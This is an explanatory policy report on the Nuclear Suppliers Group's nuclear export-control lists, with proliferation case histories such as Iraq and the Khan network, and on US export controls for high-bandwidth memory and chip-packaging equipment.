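Frequency changers are also on the trigger list if they are especially designed or prepared for the gas centrifuge process, as a note at the head of 3.A.1 explains. Two units with the same output could therefore fall under different lists because one was designed for centrifuges and the other for general industry. A customer for the centrifuge unit needs a government assurance and full-scope safeguards, while a customer for the industrial unit goes through the dual-use procedure, in which safeguards are a factor for the licensing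 officer to consider. The technical parameters provide a backstop where the purpose test is easiest to evade. If an exporter misdescribes what a powerful unit was designed for, the unit still needs a licence because its measured performance puts it on the dual-use list.

Entry 3.A.1 can cover a frequency changer whatever name it is sold under. Its notes say that products sold as converters, inverters, generators, test equipment, power supplies and five kinds of variable or adjustable drive may meet the entry's limits. If the maker intends a frequency changer for a particular machine or consumer product, such as a vehicle, the entry applies only if the frequency changer would still meet those limits after removal. In doubtful cases the government decides, taking into account the unit's hardware and software constraints.

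### Parts, used machines and software keys

Sellers could get round precise entries by changing the form in which they ship a product. Some of the list's general notes deal with this.

One note concerns a listed component inside an unlisted machine. The machine needs the same treatment as the component if the component is its "principal element" and the buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. Governments weigh the quantity, value and know-how involved. A large, cheap cabinet built around one expensive frequency changer would probably qualify, but a production line that contains one as a small part probably wouldn't. This judgement is much less precise than a limit in micrometres, and two governments could reasonably disagree. When the seller instead ships an item as separate parts, the same note applies as on the trigger list, and the search for a definition of component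 parts is likewise unfinished.

Every entry applies to both new and second-hand items. Machine tools can work for decades and change owners several times, so the controls cover dealers and factories selling old equipment as well as manufacturers.

A newer problem is that makers can use software to hold some units of a powerful product below the control limit. A restricted frequency changer's hardware may be capable of 600 hertz even though the buyer can't reach that frequency. The NSG therefore lists the means of unlocking it. Entry 3.D.2 covers software, encryption keys and codes specially designed to "enhance or release" the performance of an unlisted frequency changer so that it meets the limits in 3.A.1. Exporting the key then requires a licence, even though exporting the restricted unit doesn't. Entry 3.D.3 covers similar software for frequency changers that are on the list, and high-speed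 cameras have a matching pair of entries.

This works only if the restriction is hard to remove without the maker's key. If a competent engineer can defeat it, the government has in effect left a listed item uncontrolled. That may be why the notes leave officials to judge the constraints case by case.

In the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), the NSG's chair explained that members had exempted from further licensing the software needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an already licensed item, along with fixes for faults. A fix loses the exemption if it also improves the item's performance, and the exemption never covers source code. The know-how for making a listed item needs as much scrutiny as the item itself, as far as national law allows. Information already in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt.

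### What the licensing officer has to weigh

Meeting the parameters means only that an export needs a licence. In deciding whether to grant one, suppliers start from the basic principle in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. Under this principle, they should not authorise a transfer for use in a nuclear explosive activity in a non-nuclear-weapon state, or in an unsafeguarded fuel-cycle activity there. They should also refuse if there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to such an activity or to nuclear terrorism, or if the transfer would conflict with the aim of preventing proliferation. The guidelines define the activities at some length but not what makes a risk unacceptable.

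Paragraph 4 lists nine factors that governments should take into account, several of which concern the recipient state. Governments should consider whether the state belongs to the NPT or a similar treaty, with IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. If it doesn't, they should consider whether it has or plans nuclear facilities outside safeguards. Other factors are whether its policies support non-proliferation, whether it complies with its obligations, and whether its export controls are good enough to stop the item, or a copy of it, from being passed on to a riskier destination.

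Other factors concern the particular sale. An officer should consider whether the item suits the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. If a small furniture workshop ordered a grinding machine accurate to 3 micrometres, the application would fail on this point even with every document in order. The officer should also consider whether the item is for an enrichment or reprocessing facility, whether the buyer has used secret or illegal purchasing channels, been refused a sale by a government, or diverted an earlier purchase, and whether there is a risk of diversion to terrorism.

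None of these factors decides the case automatically. Full-scope safeguards are a condition of supply for trigger-list items, but for dual-use items they are only one of nine considerations, so a supplier may sell a machine tool to a car plant in a country without them. This flexibility accommodates ordinary trade, but it also means two governments can apply the same guidelines to the same buyer and reach opposite results.

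Before authorising a transfer, the supplier should obtain an end-use statement from the buyer saying what the item is for and where it will be. Authorities could later check the stated location, which makes the statement more useful than a general promise of peaceful use. The supplier should also obtain an explicit assurance that neither the item nor any replica of it will be used in a nuclear explosive activity or an unsafeguarded fuel-cycle activity. If the assurance did not cover replicas, a buyer could keep the original machine in a car plant, copy it, and use the copies for either purpose without violating the assurance.

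The promises still apply if the buyer wants to pass the item on. Before exporting to a country that doesn't adhere to the guidelines, the supplier should obtain an assurance that nobody will retransfer the item or a replica to a third country without the supplier's consent. Any state can adhere without joining the NSG by writing to the head of the IAEA and declaring that it will follow the guidelines. But neither the group nor its members verify these declarations, so the easier terms for adhering states depend partly on trust.

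The guidelines don't require anyone to visit the declared location after delivery. Paragraph 8 allows suppliers to add their own conditions, which could include visits, but the common standard requires only checks before the sale and written promises about what happens afterward. IAEA inspectors don't make these visits either, because safeguards apply to nuclear material and a machine tool in a car plant contains none.

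### Unlisted goods and refused sales

A determined buyer can use a definitive list to learn exactly which products to avoid. The NSG therefore added a catch-all control at a 2004 meeting in Göteborg. Under this control, set out in paragraph 5, national law should require authorisation for any unlisted item that is or may be intended, even in part, for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity. A three-axis milling machine with an accuracy of 10 micrometres normally needs no licence under the guidelines, but it needs one if there are signs that the buyer wants it for a weapons programme.

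The catch-all control is narrower than the basic principle in that it covers nuclear explosive activities but does not mention fuel-cycle activities outside safeguards, although paragraph 8 lets each supplier apply the guidelines to other significant items. A licensing officer can always compare a data sheet with a list, but the catch-all control applies only if the exporter or the government has some reason to suspect the buyer. Each country decides through its licensing practice how much suspicion is enough and who must act on it.

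If one country refuses a sale and another approves it, the buyer still gets the machine and the first country loses the business. The notification procedure of 1992 deals with this. A government that refuses to authorise a dual-use transfer notifies the other members, and they should not approve such a transfer without first consulting that government.

After consulting a member that refused a sale, another member can still approve it, because licensing remains a national decision. But it can't claim it didn't know about the refusal, and it has to explain itself to a partner whose cooperation it may want later. Refusal notices also affect later decisions, because an earlier refusal to the same end-user is one of the factors in paragraph 4. For unlisted items, the guidelines only encourage members to share information about refusals under the catch-all control.

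Notices probably work better for clear refusals than for doubtful cases. The guidelines don't require a notice when an official quietly persuades a company not to apply, because no application has been refused.

### How members revise the lists

Fixed numbers go out of date. At a meeting in Christchurch in 2010, the NSG began what it called a fundamental review of both its lists. Technical experts went through the entries over three years, and members completed the review in Prague in 2013 with 54 agreed amendments, according to the IAEA. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) instead gives a start date of 2009 and a total of 53 changes in its *Proposal to Amend the Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations*.

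The Prague meeting also set up a Technical Experts Group to keep the lists current between large reviews. It meets when it receives a referral from the NSG's Consultative Group, which handles questions about the guidelines between annual meetings. The experts may have to judge whether an entry is missing or unnecessary, whether a parameter is out of date, or whether the lists properly account for a new technology. They make recommendations, and NSG members decide by consensus.

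The 2019 letter from the NSG's chair illustrates the usual scale of these changes. Members added an entry for equipment used to produce tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. They reworded another entry, meant only for systems that purify hydrogen isotopes, because exporters could have read it as covering all purification systems based on metal hydrides. They replaced an outdated unit of atomic mass to close a possible legal loophole. They also removed an entry on heavy-water equipment because an expanded trigger-list entry had made it unnecessary, which shows that the boundary between the two lists can move. The group published its revised lists of July 2023 with explanations and tables comparing the old and new wording, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated* (2023).

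Governments still have to write an agreed change into national law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group posts amendments on its website after each annual meeting and every three years sends the IAEA a consolidated text to publish. Each government chooses whether to act on the annual notice or wait for the IAEA's version.

Some NSG changes take years to enter national law. An American rule adopting NSG changes took effect on 18 August 2023, according to Mondaq's *BIS promulgates CCL changes based on Nuclear Supplier Group commitments*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes* traces the rule's contents to meetings in June 2019 and June 2022, so the older changes took more than four years to adopt. The EU puts the NSG's controls into a regulation that binds all its member states directly. The version in the European Commission's *List of dual-use items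 referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) appeared in November 2025 and adopted the NSG's text of July 2024. In September 2026, the Commission announced an update with the group's 2025 decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

During such delays, members apply different versions of the same list. The 2025 amendment extended the turboexpander entry to machines that work with helium. Until every member has adopted it, a company in one NSG country may need a licence to export a machine that a competitor in another NSG country can export without one.

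## How well have the two nuclear lists worked?

Some states have got round both lists or never needed the items on them, which is a much bigger problem than a delay of a year or two in updating national law. It is hard to tell how much the lists slowed these states down, because a weapons programme can also run late through bad management, a poor choice of technology, sabotage or a leader's loss of interest. Most of the evidence concerns gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that modern plants use to enrich uranium.

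### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted full-scope safeguards. Foreign governments suspected from the early 1980s that it wanted a nuclear weapon, because it was visibly acquiring several kinds of fuel-cycle technology. They learned of its centrifuge programme only after the 1991 war, when Iraq disclosed it during an IAEA inspection. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the US State Department, recounts the case in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014).

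The trigger list was little help because much of what Iraq bought wasn't on it. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* records that the Zangger Committee added centrifuge details in 1984. These may have made finished parts harder to buy, but they didn't cover the industrial equipment Iraq could use to make them. The suppliers also had no working forum in which to compare Iraq's orders. According to the NSG's own background paper, which the IAEA published on its behalf, the group was not active between 1978 and 1991.

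Iraq also had good advice. By Kemp's account, only Iraq and South Africa received foreign help with centrifuges that was both technically sound and early enough to speed up their programmes. In both cases the help came from experienced German engineers, and customs officers can stop shipments of equipment much more easily than they can stop engineers from giving advice.

It is hard to credit either list with delaying Iraq. The war stopped Iraq's nuclear programme before the dual-use list existed. The trigger list may have slowed the programme by forcing Iraq to make things it would otherwise have imported. Kemp is generally sceptical of export controls, but in MIT News' *3 Questions* he concedes that Iraq's institutions may have held it back and that barriers to technology can make institutional weaknesses worse.

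### The Khan network

In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, stole designs and information about suppliers. He used them in Pakistan's weapons programme and later sold the technology abroad. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces its spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. No government had licensed these transfers, so the conditions of supply never applied.

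Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, calls the overall result of the Khan affair a success for non-proliferation, even though it looks like a disaster for export controls, because the network slowed its own customers. Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they described a machine that its European developer had already abandoned. They also lacked the tacit knowledge that engineers gain through practice and can't easily write down, such as why the designers had chosen one material over another. Pakistan gave up a simpler design of its own to pursue the stolen one, which took about six years to complete, compared with an average of about two years for independent programmes that chose simpler machines.

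That comparison probably overstates how much the stolen design slowed Pakistan, Libya and Iran. Montgomery points out that the states seeking outside help are often the least able to use it, so these three might have been slower than average with any design. Khan said the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how.

Because Khan's customers relied on the same parts, intelligence agencies also had something to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that he was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they followed a cargo of parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, which the authorities intercepted. The discovery exposed the plans of several customers at once and helped governments negotiate an end to Libya's programme.

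Intelligence agencies did most of this work. Export controls helped by making open purchases difficult, which left buyers dependent on a network that the agencies could infiltrate. But a warning delays a programme only if somebody acts on it, and at least three years passed between the first knowledge of the Libyan shipments and the seizure. By Montgomery's account, the agencies let the network run until it seemed dangerous.

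The factory was in Malaysia, which didn't belong to the NSG. Member states' licensing rules did not cover goods made and shipped elsewhere, unless someone in a member state had supplied the machines or materials. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states, including those outside the NSG, to set up and enforce their own controls. Its effect depends on each state having officials who can carry it out. The NSG adopted its catch-all control within weeks of the resolution.

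### Iran and North Korea

Iran had begun work on centrifuges before it dealt with Khan, but his design then caused it years of trouble. Iranian engineers recognised that the machine was poor, but they couldn't test their first centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. Foreign knowledge of the equipment also helped governments sabotage Iran's plant, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus. Montgomery attributes the delay to all of these causes and to export controls that made procurement difficult, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

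The delay was temporary. By 2014 Gregory Jones, another contributor to Sokolski's volume, had concluded that Iran's weapons capability was too advanced to stop and that other governments would have to accept it. In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the level power reactors need.

In Iran's case, the lists also came closest to working as part of a treaty. The 2015 nuclear agreement required suppliers to seek international approval, through a procurement channel, before selling Iran goods on the NSG's lists. Under the ordinary guidelines, each supplier government would have decided alone. The NSG received briefings on the channel from 2016 to 2025.

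North Korea made better choices than Khan's other customers. It picked a superior Pakistani centrifuge design and moved quickly to make the parts at home, probably by 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not bring that test forward and controls on centrifuge parts could not have prevented it.

An order for aluminium tubes had been a warning, because their dimensions suited the Pakistani design. American officials later found traces of highly enriched uranium on samples that North Korea gave them. Montgomery thinks better handling of this intelligence could have constrained the programme. But Iraq had also ordered aluminium tubes, and those turned out to be for rocket motors. An order for a dual-use item could always have an innocent explanation, so an officer who sees only the order can miss a nuclear programme or wrongly suspect one.

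Security Council resolutions now prohibit the supply of any NSG-listed item to North Korea, but North Korea can still make what it has already learned to produce. It may also have become a supplier, since Kemp's chapter reports a belief that it provided Syria with a complete nuclear reactor. A reactor is clearly a trigger-list item, but the guidelines do not bind a seller outside the group.

These programmes exposed three kinds of gap: goods that no entry covered, goods whose performance fell below the control values, and listed goods that national authorities failed to stop. Revising the lists can narrow the first two, but narrowing the third depends on staff, money and political will in each country.

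### Could most states manage without imports?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, makes the main sceptical case. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and ordinary manufacturing has improved greatly since then, while the machine's requirements haven't changed. Kemp studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British assessments. He concludes that nearly all states could now build the basic machine without foreign help or materials that governments can effectively control. Because a small centrifuge plant is also hard to detect, he wants policy to concentrate on why states seek nuclear weapons.

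According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's volume, programmes without foreign assistance took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a centrifuge ready for mass production. Early American and British teams did it in about 15 months with no more than 15 technical staff. Australia was the slowest on record at almost six years, but its team never exceeded six people. Kemp counted 14 countries that succeeded with resources that "many or most of today's developing countries" could find, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

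An earlier attempt at control also came too late. In 1960 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that centrifuges could complicate efforts to limit nuclear arms, and Washington persuaded Western governments to classify their research. But the United States had already published most of the basic information, and within a decade nine countries had working centrifuge programmes.

Kemp's figures measure only the time until a centrifuge is ready for mass production. Getting a bomb would take longer, because a state also has to build a plant, enrich the uranium and design a weapon. Many of the programmes in his sample belonged to industrial countries, such as Germany, Japan and Sweden, that weren't trying to evade inspectors or sanctions. A poorer state working in secret would probably need more time even to reach mass production. Kemp accepts part of this objection, naming Libya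 and possibly Iraq as states whose political and bureaucratic institutions hindered the work.

Matthew Kroenig and David Albright took a very different view at an event that Carnegie (2010) hosted, arguing that those who pursue nuclear weapons usually get help from other states, companies and illicit networks. The two positions are partly compatible, since Kemp describes what states could do, while Kroenig and Albright describe what weapons-seekers have generally done. They disagree about whether the help was necessary. Kemp thinks China, India, Pakistan, Iran, South Africa and Brazil either had already succeeded when help arrived or would almost certainly have succeeded without it, though for Iran at least, this is a guess about what would have happened without help.

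They also draw different lessons about warning. Montgomery's examples of useful intelligence come mostly from purchases. Kemp replies, in effect, that a state making its own equipment places few orders that could reveal its programme. Governments have detected most nuclear weapons programmes early but missed most centrifuge programmes. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it only about 34 years later.

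The evidence suggests that controls delay and expose states with weak industries much more than states with strong ones. Kemp is probably right that this effect shrinks as ordinary industry improves, but it hasn't disappeared, because several states that have recently wanted nuclear weapons were poor at running large technical projects.

### Counting the states with bombs

Researchers can't easily measure what the lists alone have achieved. NSG members apply broadly the same controls to the whole world, so there is no comparison group, and they don't publish their notices of refused sales. The closest available measure is the number of states that acquired nuclear weapons in different periods.

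Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) counts seven new nuclear states between 1945 and 1974, about one every four years, and two between 1975 and 1990, or one every eight years. In the 24 years from 1991 to 2014, one state acquired the bomb and another, South Africa, gave it up.

The fall began at about the same time as the NSG, but Gheorghe attributes most of it to the great powers. She argues that suppliers compete for market share, so a buyer can play them off against one another to get looser terms. A buyer that approaches four of ten suppliers at a time has 210 combinations to choose from. The great powers can restrain this competition, most effectively when one of them dominates and least effectively when several are rivals. On her account, common rules on supply work only as long as the great powers are willing to enforce them.

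The numbers are too small to be conclusive. Moving a single bomb from one period to the next would noticeably change the result, and superpower relations improved at about the same time as the suppliers began to coordinate. The count also leaves out states that stop just short of a weapon but could build one quickly. Kemp told MIT News that most countries with centrifuges have chosen to stop there, partly because they value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation. If so, much of the decline comes from states that could have built a bomb but chose not to.

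### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. NSG members met in Vienna that October, discussed the tests and reaffirmed their commitment to the guidelines. Neither country had full-scope safeguards, so the 1992 rule barred both from buying trigger-list items except in rare safety cases.

In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation, and in September 2008 the NSG agreed to make an exception for India. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol, follow the NSG's guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, members may supply India's safeguarded civilian facilities with items from both lists. They report approved trigger-list transfers to one another and consult regularly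 about the policy.

Supporters could say that the exception brought more Indian reactors under inspection and gave India a reason to control its own exports. Critics objected that India had gained a main benefit of NPT membership while keeping its weapons, and that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for military use. The decision was also hard to reconcile with a principle NPT parties had endorsed in 1995, that new supply should require full-scope safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. A group of parties reaffirmed that principle at a preparatory meeting for the 2026 review conference, according to a United Nations record.

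China's reactor sales to Pakistan raised the same problem without a formal exception. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it had already agreed to build reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. It later agreed to supply more and argued that its earlier commitments covered them, which the United States and other members disputed. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards, but Pakistan's other nuclear activities are not, so the sales fell short of the full-scope standard.

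In May 2010, during the dispute, the Chinese foreign ministry's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010) described China's nuclear export controls as stringent. The group had no vote or tribunal to decide whether the sales were consistent with that description. The other members could complain, but China went on to build further reactors near Karachi.

In both cases a major power wanted to trade with a partner that could not meet the standard. The United States persuaded the group to change the rule, while China relied on its own interpretation of it. Gheorghe's theory would predict more such cases as great-power rivalry grows, and she warns that the conditions for restraining suppliers may already be eroding.

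### What 48 governments can agree on

The consensus rule has kept India out of the group itself, with China leading the opposition. India was still waiting in June 2026, nearly 18 years after the exception. That month, Newswav's *Slovakia reaffirms “constructive approach” for India’s Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* quoted a joint statement in which Slovakia restated its position.

Technical work on the lists has continued even though relations between members have become much worse. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the NSG and have been fighting a full-scale war since 2022, yet the group agreed changes to its lists in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Specialists can apparently agree on technical details, such as the wording of a turboexpander entry, even when their governments agree on little else.

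The other results of recent plenary meetings were modest. According to Tropepi, members exchanged views on working with companies and universities in 2023 and held a workshop with industry in 2024. At the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in Cape Town in 2025, they finished reviewing advice on transfers of know-how and on company compliance programmes, and held a seminar for African states. The main new development Tropepi reported in May 2026 was an updated edition of the background paper.

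That paper credits the NSG with responding to major crises in 1978, 1992 and 2004. All three responses came after a failure, and the latest was more than twenty years ago.

Some members also worry that the controls go too far. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, used the opening speech at Cape Town to urge the group to resist "unwarranted restrictions and conditionalities", particularly on developing countries (*Minister Ronald Lamola*, 2025). He argued that respect for peaceful nuclear trade would encourage states outside the NSG to adopt its lists voluntarily. The group needs such states, as the Malaysian factory showed, but it can't easily reassure them while tightening its rules.

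### The separate records of the two lists

The trigger list has the better record. By Gheorghe's count, nuclear trade contributed in varying degrees to the weapons programmes of eight states, including China, France, India and Israel. Khan's customers turned instead to stolen designs and a black market, which suggests that buying directly had become harder. Other governments could at least see the decisions to supply India and Pakistan, and could object or attach conditions.

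The trigger list's conditions of supply also produce information. According to King's College London, states with an Additional Protocol notify the IAEA of their nuclear exports, so inspectors can check whether the recipient has declared the same items. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) argues that a civil nuclear programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected, even though it gives the state more technical capacity. If Miller is right, the greater chance of detection can offset some of the risk of supplying a reactor under safeguards.

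One drawback of restricting the most dangerous plants is that it has made alternatives more attractive. Kemp describes how efforts to keep plutonium out of reach favoured reactors that need enriched uranium. Countries that depended on the United States or the Soviet Union for this fuel then had a reason to develop centrifuges, especially after the United States briefly stopped taking new orders in 1973.

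The dual-use list has a shorter and weaker record. It began in 1992, so Iraq's purchases before then don't count as a failure of the list, and no case shows that it stopped a programme on its own. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that controls on dual-use goods leave governments reacting to buyers who keep adapting. The best evidence for the list comes from states such as Libya and Iran, which had to buy equipment abroad and so lost time and attracted attention. The list has much less effect on a state that can make the equipment itself, as North Korea learned to do.

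## How do today's export controls sort memory and packaging tools?

AI hardware has no equivalent of the NSG, but governments already restrict exports of some of it, and the United States has the most detailed rules. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods that may need an export licence. It added powerful AI processors in October 2022, then high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and some of the machines used to make it in December 2024. These controls form rough tiers that resemble the nuclear lists in places.

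Most of these controls apply to exports to Macau and 24 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These destinations are the "restricted countries" below, although the rules are mainly about China.

### Two thresholds for memory

Until December 2024 Chinese companies could buy HBM in very large volumes, according to CSIS, because American rules concentrated on processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed that gap with an entry based on a single control parameter:

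memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A memory stack needs a licence for export to the restricted countries if its density, meaning its bandwidth divided by its area, is above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack that moves 250 gigabytes a second and covers 100 square millimetres has a density of 2.5, so it needs a licence. If the maker split it into two stacks, each with half the bandwidth and half the area, both would still have a density of 2.5. The bureau says it chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone might not have covered the smaller stacks, and a chip designer could have used twice as many to get the same bandwidth.

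When the rule appeared, every HBM stack in production exceeded the limit. The entry covers any DRAM with a high enough bandwidth density, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standards, so a maker can't avoid the control by renaming the product or designing it to a different standard. If the stack is already inside a package, the exporter uses the package's bandwidth and area instead. This creates a small loophole, because a larger package lowers the figure. In a package of 130 square millimetres, the imaginary stack would fall below the limit, to about 1.9. Modern HBM is so far above the limit that it would need an impractically large package to do the same.

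An HBM stack on its base die still counts as memory. Once a packager joins it to a processor, the HBM entry no longer applies if the package's main function is processing. Whether the finished chip needs a licence then depends on the entries for AI processors, which use measures of computing performance. The HBM entry therefore mostly covers stacks shipped from a memory plant to a packaging plant.

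The second threshold, 3.3, sets the upper limit of an exception for older memory.

| Memory bandwidth density | Export to a restricted country |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | The HBM entry doesn't apply |
| Above 2 but below 3.3 | Needs a licence unless the sale meets the conditions of the exception |
| 3.3 or above | Needs a licence, and the exception isn't available |

CSIS says the country-wide control begins at 3.3. The rule itself starts at 2, but the exception makes the practical difference small. Officials told CSIS that they meant to keep allowing sales of HBM2, which dates from 2016, under strict checks.

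The chance of getting a licence depends on who owns the buyer. If a company in a restricted country has its headquarters and ultimate parent elsewhere, officials presume approval. They presume denial for other buyers in those countries. The rule also applies to Chinese companies abroad, so Huawei can't avoid it by buying memory through a subsidiary in Vietnam. It covers Samsung's and SK hynix's memory stacks too, because both companies use American equipment to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected all the changes in the rule, including those for tools, to add only 75 licence applications a year, perhaps because few exporters apply when they expect a refusal.

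### An exception that counts stacks

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets some of the older stacks go to restricted countries without an individual licence. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country, and can't have an ultimate parent in a restricted country. The sale then has to follow these steps:

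1. The company that designed the finished package buys the stacks directly. The exporter can't sell them through a distributor.
2. The exporter ships them directly to the packaging site. The only intermediaries allowed are freight and customs agents that the site has hired. A plant in a restricted country that also produces advanced chips can't be the packaging site.
3. If the packager has its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country, and no parent in a restricted one, it can send the finished packages to the designer. It must confirm in writing that it has done so. Any other packager must send them back to the exporter.
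4. The exporter counts the stacks in the returned packages and compares the total with the number it shipped. It keeps a record that the bureau can ask to see.
5. A discrepancy of more than 1 percent raises a "red flag". The exporter must resolve it before sending the packages on to the designer, or shipping more memory to that designer or packager. If it can't, it has 60 days from finding the discrepancy to report the details to the bureau.

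The finished product generally can't exceed the performance limits for AI processors, so the exception allows old memory into Chinese products other than advanced AI chips. Companies working under a separate temporary licence have some leeway. The 2024 rule set that licence to expire for HBM at the end of December 2026.

Suppose an exporter ships 10,000 stacks and must stop and investigate if more than 1 percent don't come back in packages. If 9,920 come back, the shortfall is 0.8 percent and raises no flag. If only 9,880 do, the shortfall is 1.2 percent and the exporter must investigate. An honest packager could easily exceed the limit. Even TSMC's mature process, in which more than 98 percent of packages work, might lose over 1 percent of its stacks if the packager returned only working packages. A dishonest packager could keep up to 100 of every 10,000 stacks without raising a flag.

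Despite this weakness, the count is a more concrete check than the end-use statement for a dual-use nuclear item, because someone compares physical quantities after delivery. It is also the part of current chip controls closest to nuclear material accounting. But the exporter does the counting and has a commercial interest in continuing to sell. The bureau expected only about ten reports a year.

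### Machines for through-silicon vias

The same rule added two kinds of etching machine used for through-silicon vias (TSVs). Their parameters stand in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, as of August 2026. One entry covers equipment designed to cut the holes for TSVs if it has all of these characteristics:

- it can etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide;
- the depth of the holes varies by no more than 2 percent across a wafer;
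- it removes silicon at more than 7 micrometres a minute.

The bureau believes the first figure separates the TSVs in advanced packages from those in older products. The other two concern mass production. At 7 micrometres a minute, a machine needs about seven minutes to cut a hole 50 micrometres deep, and uneven holes would ruin many of the dies on a wafer. A slower laboratory machine could make a few good stacks but would struggle to supply an AI chip industry.

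Like the trigger-list entry for power supplies in electromagnetic enrichment, this entry combines design purpose with measurable performance, but it has no test procedure like the one in the NSG's machine-tool entry. Etching slows as a hole gets deeper and narrower, so the speed a maker reports depends on the dimensions of the hole it chose to measure. Two governments applying the same three numbers could therefore disagree about whether a machine near the limit is controlled.

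The other entry covers machines for the "reveal etch", the step that removes the last silicon from the back of the wafer after grinding and exposes the ends of the vias. It applies to dry etchers that cut in one direction and have four features: at least two independent radio-frequency sources, at least two independent gas sources, the ability to compensate for uneven thickness left by the grinder, and the ability to detect when the vias are exposed. It sets no limits on speed or accuracy. A maker could probably leave out one of the four features more easily than it could disguise a machine's performance, but without the last two it would be hard to stop at the right depth on every wafer.

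### Controls by country and controls by use

Both via-etching entries are in category 3B001 of the American list. Exporters need a licence to send these machines to any buyer in a restricted country, whatever the buyer plans to make. The Bureau of Industry and Security put a second group of tools into two new categories, 3B993 and 3B994. These tools can help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in making older ones, so the bureau decided that they "do not warrant nationwide license requirements". Whether exporters need a licence for them depends mainly on the buyer or the use.

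This is close to the NSG's division between its trigger and dual-use lists. The bureau says the newly revised parts of 3B001 cover equipment used exclusively or designed specifically for advanced chips. It moved seven kinds of equipment, including certain annealing and cleaning machines, to the less strict group because plants making older chips already used them.

The American rules also contain something like the NSG's catch-all control. An exporter needs a licence for almost anything under American jurisdiction if it knows, or has reason to know, that the goods will help a plant in a restricted country produce advanced chips. In December 2024 the bureau changed the definition of advanced DRAM to include HBM. The old definition was based on the spacing of features on the chip, so a maker could stay outside the control by leaving the spacing alone and stacking dies to store more data in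 the same area. The new definition used storage per square millimetre or the size of a memory cell, so a plant making HBM could count as advanced even if its individual dies were fairly ordinary.

The bureau also published warning signs for exporters. One is a plant for older chips ordering a machine it wouldn't need at its level of technology. Another is an order from a distributor with no factory, for a machine the supplier normally customises for its user. A third is a building physically connected to a plant that makes advanced chips, since wafers could move between the two. A licensing officer working from the NSG's guidelines would similarly ask whether an item suits the stated use and the buyer.

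Controls based on end use have been easy to get around. In 2024, anonymous industry sources told CSIS that the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and YMTC, along with Huawei, had kept buying American equipment through shell companies and partner firms. A buyer can plausibly claim that many of the tools used for advanced chips are for an older production line, so a false explanation is hard to disprove. CSIS points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. Iraq created a very similar problem for nuclear suppliers with its industrial purchases.

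### Bonders, thinning tools and interposer tools

The American list has surprisingly few controls on the rest of the packaging line. Several machines appear only in 3B991, a category that the United States controls for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporters normally need no licence to ship them to China. Many of the entries in 3B991 describe much older technology.

| Equipment | American entry | Licence needed for every buyer in China? |
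|---|---|---|
| Etcher for TSVs that meets the three limits | 3B001.c.4 | Yes |
| Reveal etcher with the required features | 3B001.c.3 | Yes |
| Machines for working on the back of wafers thinner than 100 µm | 3B991.b.1.k | No |
| Lithography machines that can print patterns below 2.5 µm but fall outside stricter entries | 3B991.b.2.f | No |
| Some die bonders with placement accuracy finer than ±10 µm | 3B991.b.3.a | No |
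| Thermocompression and hybrid bonders | No entry by name | No |

The die-bonder entry covers program-controlled machines "specially designed" for "hybrid integrated circuits", which are assemblies that combine chips with other components. The term is unrelated to hybrid bonding, despite the similar name. Some bonders for advanced packaging may still fit the die-bonder entry's wording. A neighbouring entry covers machines that make several bonds in one operation, as a thermocompression bonder does when it joins a die through thousands of microbumps. But the examples in that entry, such as tape bonders, suggest that its drafters had simpler machines in mind.

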